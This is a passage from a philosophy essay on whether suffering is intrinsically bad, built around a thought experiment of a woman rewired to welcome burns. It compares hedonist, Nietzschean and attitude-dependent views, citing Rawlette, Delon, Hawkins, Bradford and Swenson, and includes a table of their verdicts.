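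But the rewired woman can introspect too. If the engineer changed only the conclusions she draws, she may still notice the badness of the burn and overrule it, which wouldn't threaten Sinhababu's argument. If the engineer changed what introspection tells her, two people can attend to the same feeling and give opposite reports. Sinhababu could reply that her introspection is broken, and that an engineer could likewise make someone report that yellow looks dim without discrediting everyone else's reports that it looks bright.

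With brightness, however, researchers can check in other ways, such as testing how quickly people pick out a yellow patch on a dark background. No similar test could reveal which of two people had correctly introspected the *value* of a burn. Sinhababu could point out that nearly everyone agrees with him, but Street can explain that agreement without assuming he's right.

Another objection is that introspection, even if reliable, may not establish enough. Almost everyone accepts that pleasure is good in the loose sense that there is nothing wrong with it and people often want it. Hedonists usually make the more definite claim that more pleasure is always better and that it is an error not to value all of it. Someone might enjoy pleasure as much as anybody, yet prefer a short and easy life to millions of happy years that required a long struggle. It is hard to see how attending more closely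 to what pleasure feels like would reveal a mistake in that preference. The same would apply to the woman at the plate. She feels the burn accurately but takes an unusual stance towards it, and how a feeling feels doesn't determine what stance to take in every part of life.

This objection works better against some hedonist claims than others. A person couldn't learn from the feel of a burn how many headaches would be as bad, or whether to put the relief of suffering ahead of friendship or knowledge. But Rawlette argues for those conclusions separately. Her first claim is only that suffering is bad in one respect, and the woman denies even that. To defend the woman, a critic has to say that "suffering is bad" in the loose sense describes how people usually respond to suffering. That may be right, but it is Street's view of value, and the limits of introspection don't establish it. A neighbour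 who accepted that view could still aim to relieve suffering, but he couldn't tell the woman that she was bound to share his aim.

### A Nietzschean defence of suffering

Delon is more sceptical about introspection than that. He draws on Friedrich Nietzsche's remark that we remain strangers to ourselves, and on research suggesting that introspection is a mixture of processes and often goes wrong. He also thinks that a horror of suffering may have historical causes, such as a culture that has come to prize comfort. He concludes that people can't know whether suffering is intrinsically bad for them. One could object that introspection fails mainly with subtle matters, such as how much of a page one sees clearly, and that severe pain isn't subtle. Delon can reply that everyone agrees severe pain feels awful, and that the question is whether this awfulness comes with a value that people can detect.

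On Delon's reading, Nietzsche thought that at least one major kind of suffering is the feeling of resistance, and that overcoming resistance is part of what makes an achievement worth having. An episode of suffering is then more than something to endure for the sake of an achievement, and has value when it can become part of an aesthetically compelling sequence of achievement. Nietzsche might therefore seem to support the woman, but the value he finds in suffering depends on the sequence it belongs to.

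The woman meets no resistance of this kind, because she wants a burn and gets one as soon as she puts her hand on the heated plate. A marathon runner who hates the pain in her legs and keeps going is a much better example of what Nietzsche admired. The woman's burns would gain value only if they became part of something she had to struggle for. She is therefore wrong to think them good in themselves, but not because they are bad in themselves.

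Parfit could object that suffering improves a story of triumph only because suffering is bad. Delon answers that the story is better because there was resistance to overcome. This is plausible for effort, since a steep hill makes a climb more impressive without being bad. It is less plausible for grief. A widow who slowly rebuilds her life has overcome something, and it is hard to describe what she has overcome without saying it was bad for her.

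Nietzsche also distrusted pity, partly because he thought it ignored what was personal in another person's suffering. The neighbour would need to know what place the burns have in the woman's life before deciding that she would be better off without them. Delon stresses that suffering being good for one person doesn't mean it would be good for anyone else, so the woman's experience gives her no grounds for thinking that burns would benefit the neighbour.

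### Views on which a person's attitude can change the verdict

If pain is bad only because the sufferer dislikes it, it is hard to explain why pain is bad for newborn babies. Hawkins, in *Subjectivists Should Say*, argues that babies under about three months old, and some simple animals, probably have no attitudes of the relevant kind, because such an attitude is a general stance for or against something, and adopting one seems to require at least the beginnings of conceptual thought. Babies still feel pain, and it would be bizarre to deny that it is bad for them. Hawkins therefore holds that unpleasant sensations are bad because of how they feel, unless the person has a positive attitude towards them, in which case they are good for that person.

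Hawkins adapts a view that Bradford (2020) proposed in *The badness of pain* and calls reverse conditionalism. On this view, pain is bad because of how it feels, but an attitude can defeat the badness. According to Hawkins, Bradford claims only that a welcomed pain is not bad, not that the attitude makes it good.

Bradford describes a person who enjoys an hour-long massage because it hurts, and it hurts more and more as it goes on. Suppose the enjoyment stays at 5 units while the unpleasantness rises from 1 to 4. If we subtract the unpleasantness from the enjoyment, the massage's value for the person falls from 4 to 1. Bradford thinks this is wrong. The person enjoys the massage as much at the end as at the start, so it is just as good for them, and the pain they enjoy doesn't count against it.

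The evidence about chillies and masochism left it uncertain whether people can enjoy unpleasantness itself. The example assumes they can, because it stipulates that the rewired woman's burns stay as unpleasant as ever. The table compares what four views imply about her and about some less unusual people.

| Whose pain | Rawlette | Attitudes alone | Bradford | Hawkins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newborn baby's | Bad | Not bad, if the baby has no attitudes | Bad | Bad |
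| An ordinary adult's burn | Bad | Bad | Bad | Bad |
| An asymbolia patient's, if it isn't unpleasant | Not bad | Not bad | Not bad | Neutral |
| A massage enjoyed because it hurts | Bad in itself, perhaps good overall | Good | Not bad | Good |
| The rewired woman's burn | Bad | Good | Not bad | Good |

If Hawkins is right, the neighbour would harm the woman by numbing her hand. If Bradford is right, the burn's unpleasantness gives him no reason to numb it, though he might not be depriving her of anything good.

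Hawkins recognises that long, extremely intense pain is a hard case. She doubts that any actual person would welcome it, but a theory should still cover someone who did. She raises the case against philosophers who want to combine Bradford's account with the view that attitudes never determine what is good for a person. They would have to accept that welcomed agony isn't bad, which they have usually wanted to deny. They could say that welcoming pain stops it from being bad only when it is mild, but then a tiny increase in pain would turn an experience from good to bad. Hawkins's own view seems to imply that the agony would be good for the person who welcomed it, and many people would take this as a reason to reject her view.

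The view that approval cancels unpleasantness only up to its own strength would avoid both the sharp line and the conclusion about agony. With 5 units of enjoyment, the whole massage stays equally good, because the pain never exceeds 4. If the woman's approval of a burn has a strength of 5 and the burn has 8 units of unpleasantness, 3 units remain bad, and the neighbour has some reason to help. A defender of this view would have to explain why approval has a limited capacity, and the view would still imply that strong enough approval makes any agony harmless.

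Swenson (2006), in *Pain and Value*, also implies a mixed verdict, but for different reasons. Swenson thinks that a pain includes a person's reaction to the sensation, and that fear, dislike and the urge to escape all contribute to how bad it is. The woman feels neither the dislike nor the urge, so her burn should be less bad than her neighbour's would be. But Swenson also thinks that pain is bad because it takes away control over one's own mind and body. If you try to hold your hand in water as it comes to the boil, your hand pulls out against your will and you find yourself inventing excuses to let it. The woman's hand wouldn't pull out like this, but a severe burn might still drive every other thought from her head, including thoughts she wanted to finish.

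Hawkins's view also implies that pain can be bad for an agent with only part of the reversal. The rats that returned to an electrified rod were drawn to something that probably hurt them, but that attraction isn't the kind of attitude Hawkins has in mind. If rats can't take a stance for or against a feeling, the shocks were bad for them however eagerly they went back. The same would be true of an animal whose motivation alone was reversed. Its keeper would have as much reason to protect it from pain as to protect any other animal, and probably more, since it wouldn't protect itself.

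The view's implications are less clear for a person who hates the burn and has only her judgement reversed. Hawkins thinks that some attitudes have more authority than others, and that a person's beliefs about value can overrule their likings. On this view, something I like doing isn't good for me if I believe it is worthless. If beliefs have the same authority over dislikes, then this person's burn is good for her even while she screams, simply because she holds a theory on which it is good. It seems more sensible to say that her theory is wrong. Hawkins could avoid this result by requiring some positive feeling as well as the belief, as Gularte does.

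Hawkins requires the attitude to be of the right kind and to arise in the right way, so the fully rewired woman's attitude may not qualify, because an engineer installed it overnight. If it doesn't, her burns are bad by default, and the neighbour has a reason to use the cream. But the neighbour can't dismiss her attitude merely because something outside her caused it, since natural selection caused his. A fairer test would be to tell her what the engineer did and offer to restore her old wiring. If she understood the offer, remembered what it was like to hate burns and still refused, Hawkins would have little reason to treat her attitude as less authoritative than anyone else's. Rawlette and Parfit would still say that she had made a terrible choice.
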